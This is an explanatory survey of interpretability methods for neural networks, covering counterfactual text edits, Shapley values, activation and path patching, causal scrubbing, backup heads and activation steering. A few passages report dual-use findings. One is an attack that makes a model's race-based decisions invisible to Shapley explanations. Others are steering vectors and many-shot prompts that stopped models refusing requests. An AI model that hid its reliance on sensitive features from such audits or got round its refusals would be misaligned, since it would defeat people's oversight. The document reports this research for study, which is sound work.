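Renaming a parameter leaves the rest of a script unchanged, but when an edit changes an applicant's gender in a CV, it is harder to say what else should stay the same. If gender affects education and work experience, the same applicant with a different gender might have a different CV. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) criticises explanation methods for ignoring this, and splits a feature's total effect on a prediction into direct and indirect effects. An edit that changes only the word for gender measures the direct effect.

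To measure the total effect, the researcher needs a causal model of how the text comes about. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, wrote such models for three kinds of text: interviews with nurses about their work, patients' descriptions of their symptoms, and personal statements by job applicants. In the nurse model, one equation sets years of experience from age:

T = 0.8·A + ε, rounded and kept between 0 and 2

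Here A is 0, 1 or 2 for three age groups, T is 0, 1 or 2 for three levels of experience, and ε is random noise. A nurse in the youngest group with ε = 0.1 has T = 0, which means 4 to 9 years of experience. Changing A to 2 while keeping the same ε gives 0.8 × 2 + 0.1 = 1.7, so T becomes 2, which means 20 to 25 years. The nurse in the edited interview is therefore both older and more experienced.

GPT-4o wrote each text from the resulting concept values, a persona and a template. It then wrote the edited version at temperature 0, using the new values with the same persona and template. Toker and colleagues call the edited version a *structural counterfactual* because their method follows Pearl's three-step procedure. They made 3,247 pairs, with texts of roughly 310 to 350 words. Human raters found that the texts correctly conveyed 94% of the concept values on average, but only 85% in the personal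 statements.

The difference between a model's output probabilities on the two texts is the true effect of the change on that model. Toker and colleagues used this difference to score eight explanation methods on five models. In the table, the error is the distance between the estimated and true effects, where 0 is perfect. The order score is the proportion of pairs of concept changes for which the method gets the direction of the difference between their effects right, where 1 is perfect.

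| Method | Error, all texts | Order, all texts | Error, symptoms | Order, symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, fine-tuned encoder | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Matching, predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Matching, exact predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Matching, sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Matching, pre-trained encoder | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
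| Rewriting by an LLM | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Erasure (LEACE) | – | – | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The five matching methods search a collection of existing texts for similar ones that have the new value of the concept, instead of editing the original, and compare the model's outputs. The best one measures similarity using the activations of a separate encoder trained on the same prediction task. Its error was 0.16 when the model under study was also a fine-tuned encoder of the same family, but 0.48 when it was GPT-4o.

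Two of the eight methods use the internals of the model under study. LEACE is an internal intervention that removes from an activation vector everything a linear classifier could use to detect a concept. ConceptShap finds a direction in activation space for each concept and estimates how much it contributes. It ranks concepts over a whole dataset and doesn't score single texts, so it is not in the table. In two rankings printed by Toker and colleagues, its top three concepts included only one of the true top three.

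This is weak evidence against internal interventions in general. LEACE was tested only on the symptom texts and on three of the five models. It also measures a different effect, because it deletes information about a symptom from the activations, whereas the reference text changes the symptom and whatever follows from it.

Rewriting by an LLM had ranked first on a 2022 benchmark whose reference texts people wrote by making small changes to restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues think it did well there because LLMs edit the way people do. They tried four instructions for the rewriting LLM, and favour the one that keeps the target concept's causes fixed and lets its consequences change. But the instruction to keep every other concept fixed had slightly better averages, with an error of 0.54 against 0.57 and an order score of 0.58 against 0.54. Perhaps the LLM changed the consequences incorrectly,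 since it was never given the equations.

The same approach works for images. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, combined a causal model of facial attributes with an image generator. For two people whom a classifier had labelled young, adding glasses changed neither label, and grey hair changed the man's label. The framework must assume that the listed concepts are independent of everything else in the image, such as the background. Otherwise, changing a concept should also change the background, and the causal model has no equation for that change.

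### An edit that changes more than intended

When asked to change only the sentiment of a text, LLMs often also fix typos, adjust the tone or change the length. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in reward models, which score responses during chatbot training. They had an LLM reverse the sentiment of responses and then restore it. The final versions' scores were distributed differently from the originals' scores, although the sentiment was the same.

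Their remedy is to compare the two rewrites with each other and leave the original out. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for positive sentiment and 1 for correct spelling. A positive review with typos gets 2. The LLM makes it negative and fixes the typos, and the result gets 1, so sentiment seems to be worth 1 point. When the LLM makes this version positive again, the result gets 3. The difference between the two rewrites is 3 − 1 = 2, which is the correct value. For a response y with positive sentiment, the estimate is

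R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)),

where R is the reward and Re(y, w) is the rewrite of y with sentiment w (1 for positive, 0 for negative).

Reber and colleagues prove that the average of such differences is unbiased under two main assumptions. The side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add to the reward separately from the target attribute. Fixing typos plausibly satisfies the first assumption. An LLM violates it if it lengthens responses to make them more helpful and shortens them to make them less helpful. In that case, rewriting twice can't show whether length is a side effect or part of what "helpful" means.

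CHIVE discards experiments in which the edit may have had side effects. A model that isn't shown the result compares the original and edited prompts and flags edits that changed several things. Another agent redoes each edit from a short description, to check whether the effect depends on the exact wording. Each check removed roughly a tenth of the claims. Karvonen and colleagues report that the tools didn't help on the unfiltered claims either.

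### Inputs unlike anything in training

An edit can also produce an input unlike those in the network's training data. This often happens when researchers delete or mask words to see which ones a classifier relied on. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives an extreme example. Someone trains a classifier on single words from a sentiment dictionary, then explains each prediction by replacing the word with a placeholder token. Every explanation depends on the classifier's output for the placeholder, which never appeared in the training data. That output depends largely on chance factors such as the random initial weights, so two classifiers that learned the dictionary equally well can get different explanations.

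Hase and colleagues argue that, for one trained model, the change in words clearly caused the change in prediction. They therefore reject a common version of this objection, that nobody can tell whether missing information or a strange input changed the output. They object instead that readers expect the explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data.

One proposed remedy is to train the classifier on masked texts as well as complete ones. This raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.7 points on average. It also changed the explanations. Removing the words that a random search picked as most important lowered the classifier's confidence by up to 24 points less than with standard training. Developers can use this remedy if they can choose how to train a model, but it doesn't help explain an existing model, because retraining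 produces a different one.

Other researchers have defended unrealistic inputs. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) discuss Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the input features. The method adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the expected output. Researchers disagree about how to fill in the features that have not yet been added.

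Their example is the function f(x1, x2) = x1, with data in which both inputs are 0 or both are 1, equally often. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so the remaining 1/2 must be divided between the two inputs. One option is to fill in x1 from the cases that share the known value of x2. If x2 is revealed first, x2 = 1 implies x1 = 1, which raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1. If x1 is revealed first, x2 adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, x2 gets (1/2 + 0)/2 = 1/4, although the output doesn't depend on it.

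The other option is to set x2 to 1 and draw x1 from all the data. The expected output stays at 1/2, so x2 correctly gets an attribution of 0. But this calculation uses f(0, 1), even though that input never occurs in the data. Janzing and colleagues accept this because they distinguish the features of real objects from the numbers a program takes as input. Only the numbers cause the output, and a program can run on any combination of them.

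*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) takes the opposite side, arguing that such combinations can hide a model's reliance on sensitive features. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, describe an attack that does this. The attacker builds a model that bases its decisions only on race for realistic inputs, then changes its behaviour on unrealistic ones until the Shapley value for race is zero.

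Two of these three had written the 2019 paper with Janzing. They still think setting features by intervention is right, but they now average only over realistic combinations. This stops the attack but doesn't help with the example above. If x2 is 1 and only realistic inputs count, x1 must also be 1, so x2 gets 1/4 again. Separating the two contributions requires a combination that never occurs, as with h1 and h2 in the toy networks.

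*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) repeats the warning about impossible combinations of feature values. Yet the analysts in its study gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that draws every missing feature independently, which makes such combinations more likely. The rating measures how easy the explanations are to follow, not whether they are correct.

Both sides are right, but about different questions. Running the program on an unrealistic input correctly shows what it computes for that input, and may be necessary to find out whether it uses x2 at all. Explaining why the program rejected real applicants requires inputs that resemble real applications. For a language model, the practical test is to try several natural versions of an edit, as the CHIVE agent did with the parameter names, because an effect that appears only with a strange version may be caused by the strangeness.

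### What an edit can establish

Input edits provide evidence about which differences in the input change the output, and by how much, but the results may not hold beyond the set of prompts tested. CHIVE's screening excluded behaviour that occurred in fewer than 30% of responses, and its conversations were between 400 and 8,000 characters long. Toker and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings of job applicants changed less with race, gender and age than those of three smaller models trained for the task. GPT-4o had written the applicants' personal statements from the researchers' causal model, so the finding might not hold for real statements.

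CHIVE's explanation of the randomNum error, written in Gemma's voice, is that Gemma relied on the parameter names "rather than tracing the arithmetic". The edits establish that the names affect the answer, but not whether Gemma does the arithmetic. Gemma might skip the arithmetic when the names suggest a range, or it might do the arithmetic correctly and let the names override the result. Both processes would produce the error in 26 of 30 responses with one pair of names and in 1 of 30 with the other. Karvonen and colleagues accept this limit, and define an explanation as a claim about behaviour, not about internal computation.

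Input edits can still rule out some explanations of how a model reaches its answer. If Gemma had produced "xqc" purely from its knowledge of famous streamers, changing the default value in the prompt would have made no difference. But no number of prompts can distinguish between explanations that predict the same output for every prompt, as with the three toy networks. To find out whether Gemma computes the correct range before giving the wrong one, researchers have to examine the activations between the prompt and the answer.

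## Experiments that copy activations from one run into another

Activation patching can help to find the components that turn a difference between two prompts into a difference between two answers.

### One pair of prompts, two directions

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains the method with subject-verb agreement. A model should continue "The manager" with "is" and "The managers" with "are". Researchers call the run that shows the behaviour under study the clean run, and the other one the corrupted run. Both prompts are normal English here, so the labels are arbitrary. Let "The manager" be the clean prompt, and let the metric be the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are". The experiment then goes as follows:

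1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations. Suppose the metric is +4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one.
2. Choose a component, such as one attention head. (Each attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel.)
3. Run one of the prompts again, but overwrite the head's output with the value saved from the other run.
4. Compare the metric with its value in the unpatched run.
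5. Repeat for the other components.

If copying one head's clean value into the corrupted run raises the score from −4 to −1, it restores 3 of the 8 points between the two runs, or 37.5%. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) scales its results this way, with the corrupted run at 0 and the clean run at 1.

Heimersheim and Nanda use "noising" for copying corrupted values into the clean run and "denoising" for copying clean values into the corrupted run. If noising makes "is" lose its lead, the clean value was necessary for that lead. If denoising puts "is" in the lead, the clean value was enough to restore the answer.

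The toy networks A and B give opposite results on these tests when x = 1 is the clean input. A is the AND gate. Noising h2 changes its output but denoising h2 doesn't, so h2 is needed but not enough. In B, the OR gate, only denoising h2 changes the output, so h2 is enough but not needed. A researcher who used only one of the tests would therefore miss h2 in one of the networks.

Denoising and noising give different results because h1 is 0 when denoising measures the effect of h2 and 1 when noising does. In A, h2 has an effect of 0 during denoising and 1 during noising, and in B these values are reversed. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in patching generally, the measured effect of a component is its own effect plus interaction terms that depend on the states of other components.

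Much of the evidence about how large such interactions are in real models comes from one circuit. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences that first mention two people, Mary and John, and then break off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, Mary. They found 26 heads that are mainly responsible for the model's answer. Some detect that "John" occurs twice. The S-Inhibition heads (S for subject) pass this information on and make later heads attend less to "John", and three Name Mover heads then copy the remaining name into the output.

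*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) measured one interaction in this circuit, between a Name Mover head and an S-Inhibition head. If patching a head moves the logit difference by 0.5, explanations that reuse this number depend on the effect staying at 0.5 after an earlier head changes. Ordinary patching can't check this because it changes one head at a time. The test added runs to compare the Name Mover's effect across two states of the S-Inhibition head. In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size. This is reassuring for these two heads, but Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that interactions hid some components in the same circuit and inflated the apparent importance of others.

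Denoising also tends to attribute the effects of earlier components to later ones. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both input words. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its saved value comes from the clean run and already reflects everything before it. A successful denoising patch therefore identifies a cross-section of the circuit and may miss much of what is upstream.

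### Different inputs down different paths

A patched head changes the input of every later component that reads it. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, restricts the change to chosen routes. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised it to any set of paths. They use a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running total:

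G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input appears four times in this formula, once for each path to the output. Giving each occurrence its own name makes it possible to change them separately:

G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

For a numerical example, let f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(u) = u². Let the base input be 1 and the source input be 0. The base output is 9 + 2 + 1 = 12. Patching the output of f₀ everywhere sets x₁ and x₃ to 0 and gives 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, a drop of 10. Setting only x₃ to 0 gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and setting only x₁ to 0 gives 9 + 0 + 1 = 10. So the path through the second layer accounts for 8 points of the drop, and the direct path to the output accounts for the other 2.

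Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace the circuit backwards. They first looked for heads that directly affect the logits and found the Name Movers. They then looked for heads that affect what the Name Movers attend to, and continued in this way towards the input.

The same technique can show that a plausible explanation is incomplete. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 assigns high probability to "athan" as the next token. In the standard account of this copying, an early head marks each token with the one before it, and a later "induction head" uses the marks to find the earlier "N" and copy what followed. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this account on a two-layer model by feeding the induction heads the original text only along the paths included in the account, and unrelated text along their other paths. A score of 0% means the account is as inaccurate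 as assuming that the induction heads don't matter, and 100% means that the model's loss stays the same on every example. The standard account scored 28.2%. Adding paths through first-layer heads that read the token at their own position raised the score to 48.6%.

*Causal scrubbing* also tests what the components compute. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* illustrates the method with a network that takes three numbers. The hypothesis is that activation A records whether the first number is greater than 3, B records the same for the second number, D records whether at least one of those two numbers is greater than 3, and nothing else matters. If so, A should be interchangeable between the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. The second and third numbers that feed into A can come from any input, and so can every activation that is irrelevant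 under the hypothesis.

The algorithm makes many such replacements at random in a single run, each with a different input. If the hypothesis is right, these replacements should preserve performance. Redwood Research describes a hypothesis as an "intervention blacklist", since the algorithm may make any swap that the hypothesis doesn't rule out. A wrong hypothesis can still pass, because the test checks whether A changes when it should matter under the hypothesis, but not how A encodes the answer.

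### Values that a component would really take

Researchers could overwrite activations with zeros, averages or noise instead of copying from another run. The main argument for copying is that components are "only ever fixed to values that they would *actually realize*", as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods.

Averages can fail this test badly. Mueller repeats an example of two neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle and whose average is the centre, which no input produces. Redwood Research adds that replacing activations with zeros or averages tests the wrong claim. Calling a component irrelevant usually means that it carries no information about the task, not that the rest of the network would work without it. Replacing the component's activation with its value on another, randomly chosen input removes that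 information and keeps everything that is typical of the component.

The argument applies to each component separately, so the combination may still be new. Suppose the two neurons on the circle have activations (1, 0) in the base run and (0, 1) in the source run. Copying only the second neuron's activation into the base run gives (1, 1), which is off the circle, although each value occurs in a normal run. The state (0, 1) in the toy networks arises in the same way.

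Adding noise to the input was once more prominent than replacing tokens. In 2022, Meng and colleagues located factual knowledge in GPT models by adding random noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Eiffel Tower", and then restoring clean activations. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing the subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum". They used 145 pairs of factual prompts and patched groups of neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL. The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible with token replacement. Across group sizes, the noise peak was two to five times as high.

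Zhang and Nanda found a likely reason for the difference between noise and token replacement in the indirect-object circuit. In clean runs, the Name Movers give the correct name an average attention of 0.58. When the researchers swapped the names, the heads attended just as selectively to the new correct name. When they added noise, attention was split between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads then recovered only 49% of the logit difference, compared with 104% under token replacement. So noise seems to remove information and also disrupt the mechanism that would use it. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and they don't dismiss the earlier results as illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, token replacement gave the sharper peak.

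Researchers have since moved towards token replacement. Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that researchers had not used noise much recently, partly because a slightly lower noise level lets the model recover the right answer. MIB supplies a fixed partner prompt for every example. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) evaluated all submitted circuits by patching from these partners. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) patches between multiple-choice questions that differ in the correct option's letter or its content.

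In the shared task's results, one fast approximation to patching found circuits that matched the full model better with partner prompts than with averages in all 11 combinations of model and task. But the evaluation also used partner prompts, which favours the partner-prompt version. On a model that researchers had trained to contain a known circuit, the version with averages identified the circuit's connections slightly better, scoring 0.78 against 0.73.

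### A patch that does more than the whole input

Mixing activations from two runs can change the output more than replacing the whole input does. In Pythia-410m, patching the adjective and verb of the movie reviews had about 120% of the total effect. The excess over 100% is unlikely to be due to chance in which reviews were chosen, because Tanyel and Ayvaz report confidence intervals with lower ends of at least 104%.

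Copying the whole layer must give 100%, because the input affects the output only through that layer. So if a researcher patches the two words first and the other positions afterwards, the second step must lower the effect by about 20 points, from 120% to 100%. In the source run, the activations at these other positions slightly weaken the answer. The base-run activations don't weaken it as much, so patching only the adjective and verb gives more than 100%.

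A score of 120% therefore correctly measures the mixed run, but it doesn't mean that the two words carry more information than the whole review.

### Redundant causes and backup heads

Patching inherits a weakness from the idea that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. Mueller illustrates this with Suzy and Billy again, but now their rocks hit the bottle at the same time. If only one of them had thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so by this test neither throw is a cause. Likewise, noising either of network B's two hidden activations alone has no effect, but noising both changes the output from 1 to 0.

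In a language model, one neuron might respond to geographical terms and another to political terms, and either might be enough to activate a later component that predicts country names. On prompts with both kinds of term, removing one neuron would have very little effect. *Representation in large language models* (2025) concludes more generally that a patch with no effect doesn't rule out a causal role for the activations.

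More varied prompts would help here, since some would contain only one kind of term. Mueller also recommends switching a component on where it is inactive, as well as off where it is active. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds this to automated circuit searches by combining noising with denoising, because standard searches often find only part of an OR gate. Redundancy can also make such searches look unreliable. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), when the network can do without any one of several connections, small differences between the input samples determine which ones the search keeps, so two searches can return different circuits for the same computation.

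Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous redundancy of this strict kind in a large language model. Parallel contributions usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. The subset tests in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* check for something similar by testing whether separate parts of a neuron group can each perform the group's function.

The evidence is much better for backups that take over when another component fails. Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Movers by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with three unrelated names. They expected the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching on the damaged model, they found other heads that now wrote the answer directly to the output. They called the eight strongest of these heads Backup Name Movers. They guessed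 that GPT-2 had learned to form such backups from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training.

Backups make the original heads look less important than they are, and are also hard to find. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2's heads by the effect of removing each one. The probability that one of the eight backups ranked above a randomly chosen other head was 0.60, barely better than chance. When the heads were ranked instead by how much their effects grew after the Name Movers were removed, the probability rose to 0.94. To use this method, researchers must already know the primary heads. When redundant components act at the same time, there is no obvious one to remove first, and a large model has too many combinations to test them all.

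Compensation is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite the Hydra study's estimate that later components make up for about 70% of a lost contribution, so about 30% of it still shows up in an ordinary ablation.

Ahmad and colleagues offer another explanation for some of this compensation. Wang and colleagues had found heads that push against the correct name in ordinary runs. If their push depends on how strongly the Name Movers write that name, it weakens when the Name Movers are removed, and the answer partly recovers without any dormant component switching on. All seven heads that Ahmad and colleagues could reach and that followed their law for graded interventions were counterweights of this kind. This distinction matters when using the experiment to explain normal behaviour, because a counterweight is part of how the model answers ordinary prompts, while a pure backup contributes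 only after damage.

### Dependence that doesn't carry along a chain

An output can depend on B, and B on A, without the output depending on A, so following the arrows in a circuit diagram can mislead. Mueller shows this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

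The same thing can happen in a network with three variables. Let a be 1 if there is a boulder, let b = a be the ducking, and let survival be

y = 1 − ReLU(a − b).

The output is 1 − ReLU(0) = 1 when a = 1, and it is also 1 when a = 0, so editing the input has no effect. Patching b from the a = 0 run into the a = 1 run gives 1 − ReLU(1) = 0, the largest possible effect. Both results are correct, because the boulder threatens the hiker by one route and saves the hiker by another, and the patch interrupts only the second.

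If A affects B and B affects C, then A also affects C, provided that all of A's influence on C passes through B and A can set B to each of its values. In a transformer, all influence from earlier layers on later ones passes through the whole residual stream after a layer, but it rarely all passes through a single head or neuron. Mueller therefore recommends reading each arrow in a circuit as a claim about only the two components it connects.

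Methods that keep a component only if it affects the final answer can miss the components that compute an intermediate feature. Mueller found this with Pythia-70M, a model that continues numbered lists. An earlier study had found a circuit that predicts "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. It contained a feature for "next in the sequence" in layer 3, but nothing that explained how the model computed that feature. Mueller ran the search again with the feature's own activation as the metric. The new circuit had features for particular numbers in layer 0, for lists of numbers in layer 1 and for increasing sequences in layer 2. It also had features for numbers in bracketed citations, which were common in the data. Keeping every local dependency would soon make a circuit too large to read, so researchers have to decide how much of the chain to explain.

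### The choice of prompts and metric

A patch tests only the difference between its two prompts. Patching between "The manager" and "The managers" therefore will not find the parts of the model that recognise English or predict that a verb comes next, even if the answer depends heavily on them. Mueller and colleagues say in *MIB* that the partner prompt largely defines the task. For example, if the partner prompt replaces a name with a random one, the experiment studies how the model chooses the right name over a random one.

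Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of replacement names affects which heads patching identifies in the indirect-object circuit. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", patching single heads missed most of the three Name Mover heads, but nearly every version of the method found all three when they changed the first "John" and "Mary" to random names. The first replacement changes which name is the answer, while the second changes the names but keeps their positions, which reveals the heads that copy them.

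The choice of metric can also hide components. When Zhang and Nanda measured the probability of the correct name, they missed one of the heads that push against that name. The probability was already 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 percentage points. The logit difference has no such floor, and both Zhang and Nanda and Heimersheim and Nanda prefer it. But in the agreement example, a patch that only removed the preference for "are" would move the logit difference from −4 to 0 and misleadingly seem to restore half of the clean behaviour. Checking the two logits separately would show whether the logit for "is" had risen.

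If a head's clean value moves that metric from −4 to −1, and "is" has really gained, the result supports the claim that the head's output carries part of the difference between "The manager" and "The managers" that affects the choice between "is" and "are". It doesn't show that the head represents grammatical number, because the head might respond to the final "s" or to this particular noun. Pairs such as "The child" and "The children" would help separate these possibilities, because the plural has no "s".

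## Activation states that no input produces

Patching h2 alone puts the toy networks in the state (0, 1), which no input produces. Interventions on language models often do something similar, because they change some activations and leave others as they were. Whether any input produces a state exactly is a separate question from how far that state is from those that ordinary inputs produce. If we add a billionth to one activation, probably no prompt produces the resulting state, but it is almost identical to one that a prompt does produce. A prompt of ten thousand random characters, on the other hand, may produce a state unlike any in normal use.

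### Steered states almost never match a prompt

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steering leads to unreachable states when it adds the same vector at every token position. With probability 1, the steered state at one position differs from the model's ordinary state at every position of every other prompt.

The proof takes two prompts and defines g as the squared distance between the steered state on the first and the ordinary state on the second. For fixed prompts, g depends on the weights and, if the steering vector is random, on that vector too. Mishra and colleagues assume that the network's activation function is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series around every point. GELU, which is common in language models, has this property. ReLU doesn't, because of its kink at zero, so the theorem doesn't cover the toy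 networks. When the activation function is real-analytic, g is real-analytic too. Unless such a function is zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set of volume zero, much as sin x is zero only at isolated points. It is therefore enough to find one choice of weights for which g is not zero.

Training starts from random weights, so the probability of starting at a zero of g is 0. Mishra and colleagues extend this to trained models using an earlier result by Nikolaou and colleagues that a finite number of training steps preserves the differences between the states of different prompts. There are only countably many pairs of prompts, so the probability that at least one pair produces a match is still 0.

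Real steering vectors are not random, and one computed from the model's own activations could exactly reproduce a state that some prompt produces. For example, adding the difference between the Louvre and Colosseum activations to the Colosseum activation gives exactly the Louvre activation. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring at least two prompts on each side of the difference. The prompts must also vary in length, and no position may hold the same token in every prompt on one side. Mishra and colleagues consider these conditions realistic, but chat models wrap every prompt in the same template tokens, which violates the condition on shared tokens. The conclusion probably still holds, since the proof needs only one suitable choice of weights, but the published version doesn't cover this case. A final theorem shows that if a vector is chosen to force a match at one position, the states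 almost surely differ at the next.

Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts on three models with at most about a billion parameters. They used two kinds of steering vector, one that stops the model from refusing requests and one that gives it an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. Their search algorithm, SipIt, recovers a prompt from its activations one position at a time, trying every token in the vocabulary and keeping the one that matches. It recovered every prompt from ordinary activations but failed at the first token every time the activations were steered.

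That failure is weaker evidence than it seems. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the ordinary activation at the first position depends on the first token alone, and the search there has just one candidate state per token. Mishra and colleagues got a more informative result when they made the algorithm accept the nearest token at each position. It usually reconstructed the original prompt, even under strong steering, so steering had not moved the activations towards those of some other prompt of the same length. They also tried longer prompts, with up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour before the question. In the Llama model, adding more examples moved the activations further from the steered ones.

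### An exact miss can be a near miss

Mishra and colleagues call their theorem intuitive because prompts are finite strings of tokens, so there are only countably many of them, while activation vectors vary continuously. Similarly, a random real number is almost surely irrational, but there are rational numbers as close to it as we like. The theorem applies equally to a steering strength of 0.000001 and to one of 30, so it doesn't show which of the two disrupts the model. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of how close prompts can come to producing a steered activation to future work.

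The proof also treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them. A vector of 2,000 activations with 16 bits each has 2^32000 possible values. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 2^33200 prompts of 2,000 tokens, so some of these prompts must produce identical vectors. With rounding, the theorem no longer shows that a steered vector almost surely matches no prompt. This doesn't make a match likely, and Mishra and colleagues found none in a version of Llama with weights rounded to 4 bits.

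Even if no prompt can produce a given activation state, a prompt may still produce the same output. Experiments by Mishra and colleagues suggest this, although they sometimes write as if no prompt could produce the steered behaviour. With 32 or 64 examples in the prompt, the Llama model often stopped refusing, although its activations were further from the steered ones than before. In another test, it copied a steered response word for word from its prompt, and the activations still didn't match. For most purposes, then, how far an intervention moves the activations and whether the later layers respond to the difference matter more than whether any input could produce the same state.

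### Swapping one coordinate

Copying only natural values can still produce an unnatural combination, as with Mueller's two neurons on a circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, use a disc to prove how far off such a combination can be. Suppose that the natural states of some class fill a disc with centre c and radius r. Take two of them, c + u and c + v, where u and v have length at most r. Copying the first coordinate of c + u into c + v gives c + (u₁, v₂), and the squared distance of this point from the centre is

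u₁² + v₂².

If u = (r, 0) and v = (0, r), both original points lie on the edge of the disc. The patched point is at distance √(r² + r²) = r√2 from the centre, about 41% more than the radius.

The same problem arises for almost any shape. Grant and colleagues show that the only convex sets that contain the results of all such swaps are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. This is because, if every swap stays inside the set, we can start at one point and replace its coordinates one at a time with values from other points, and so build every combination of the coordinate values found in the set. A convex set that contains all these combinations is a box.

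The proof shows that some swaps leave the disc, but not that most do. For two points chosen at random from the whole disc, a swap leaves it with probability 1/2 − 4/π², or about 9.5%. If the natural states lie only on the rim, as with Mueller's neurons, almost every swap leaves the set. The risk therefore depends on the shape of the set of natural states, which researchers have to measure in a real model.

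### Distances in language models

Grant and colleagues measured the divergence that three common methods cause in language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters:

- In mean-difference patching, they added the average difference between two conditions to the activations. The experiment concerned how a model keeps track of which attribute belongs to which entity.
- With a sparse autoencoder, they replaced 2,000 activation vectors with the autoencoder's reconstructions of them.
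- The third method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which directions of an activation vector to patch so that the output follows a hypothesised causal model. They compared 1,000 patched vectors with natural ones.

Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the average distance that the points in one set have to move to form the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger between intervened and natural activations than between two sets of natural activations. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't invalidate the methods or the claims based on them. The distance covers all dimensions of the activations, including any that the later layers ignore.

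Indirect evidence suggests that large displacements do harm. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, steered two models with increasing strength and compared the probabilities of matched answers, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. The ratio of the two probabilities measures the model's preference between the reviews, and their sum measures how likely it is to write either one rather than nonsense or something off-topic. As steering became stronger, the preference first grew roughly in proportion and then levelled off. The sum was highest near zero strength and fell as steering became stronger in either direction.

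Xu and colleagues explain the fall by assuming that natural activations lie near a low-dimensional surface, and that the later layers handle a state less reliably the further it is from this surface. Curves based on this assumption fit the data well, but they use the strength of the intervention as a stand-in for distance from the surface. Xu and colleagues also saw similar curves when they changed the model's weights instead of steering it, so the fall may be a more general effect of large changes.

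### Changes that the later layers ignore

Suppose the next step of a network multiplies the activation vector h by a matrix W. A change v with Wv = 0 then has no effect, because

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh.

Changes to the activations that don't affect the result of multiplying by W form the *null space* of W. For example, if the step only adds two activations, it gives 7 for both (2, 5) and (5, 2), because the changes of +3 and −3 cancel. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to all the later layers together. A change is in the behavioural null space if adding it to any of the natural states under study leaves the output the same. They consider this kind of divergence from natural states harmless for many claims.

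A change can also leave the output the same because the later layers use only part of the information in an activation. For example, two activations might rise and fall together, so that (1, 1) and (5, 5) occur naturally but (5, 1) never does. If the later layers use only the sign of the second activation, copying its value from (1, 1) into (5, 5) gives (5, 1) but doesn't change the output, because the sign is still positive.

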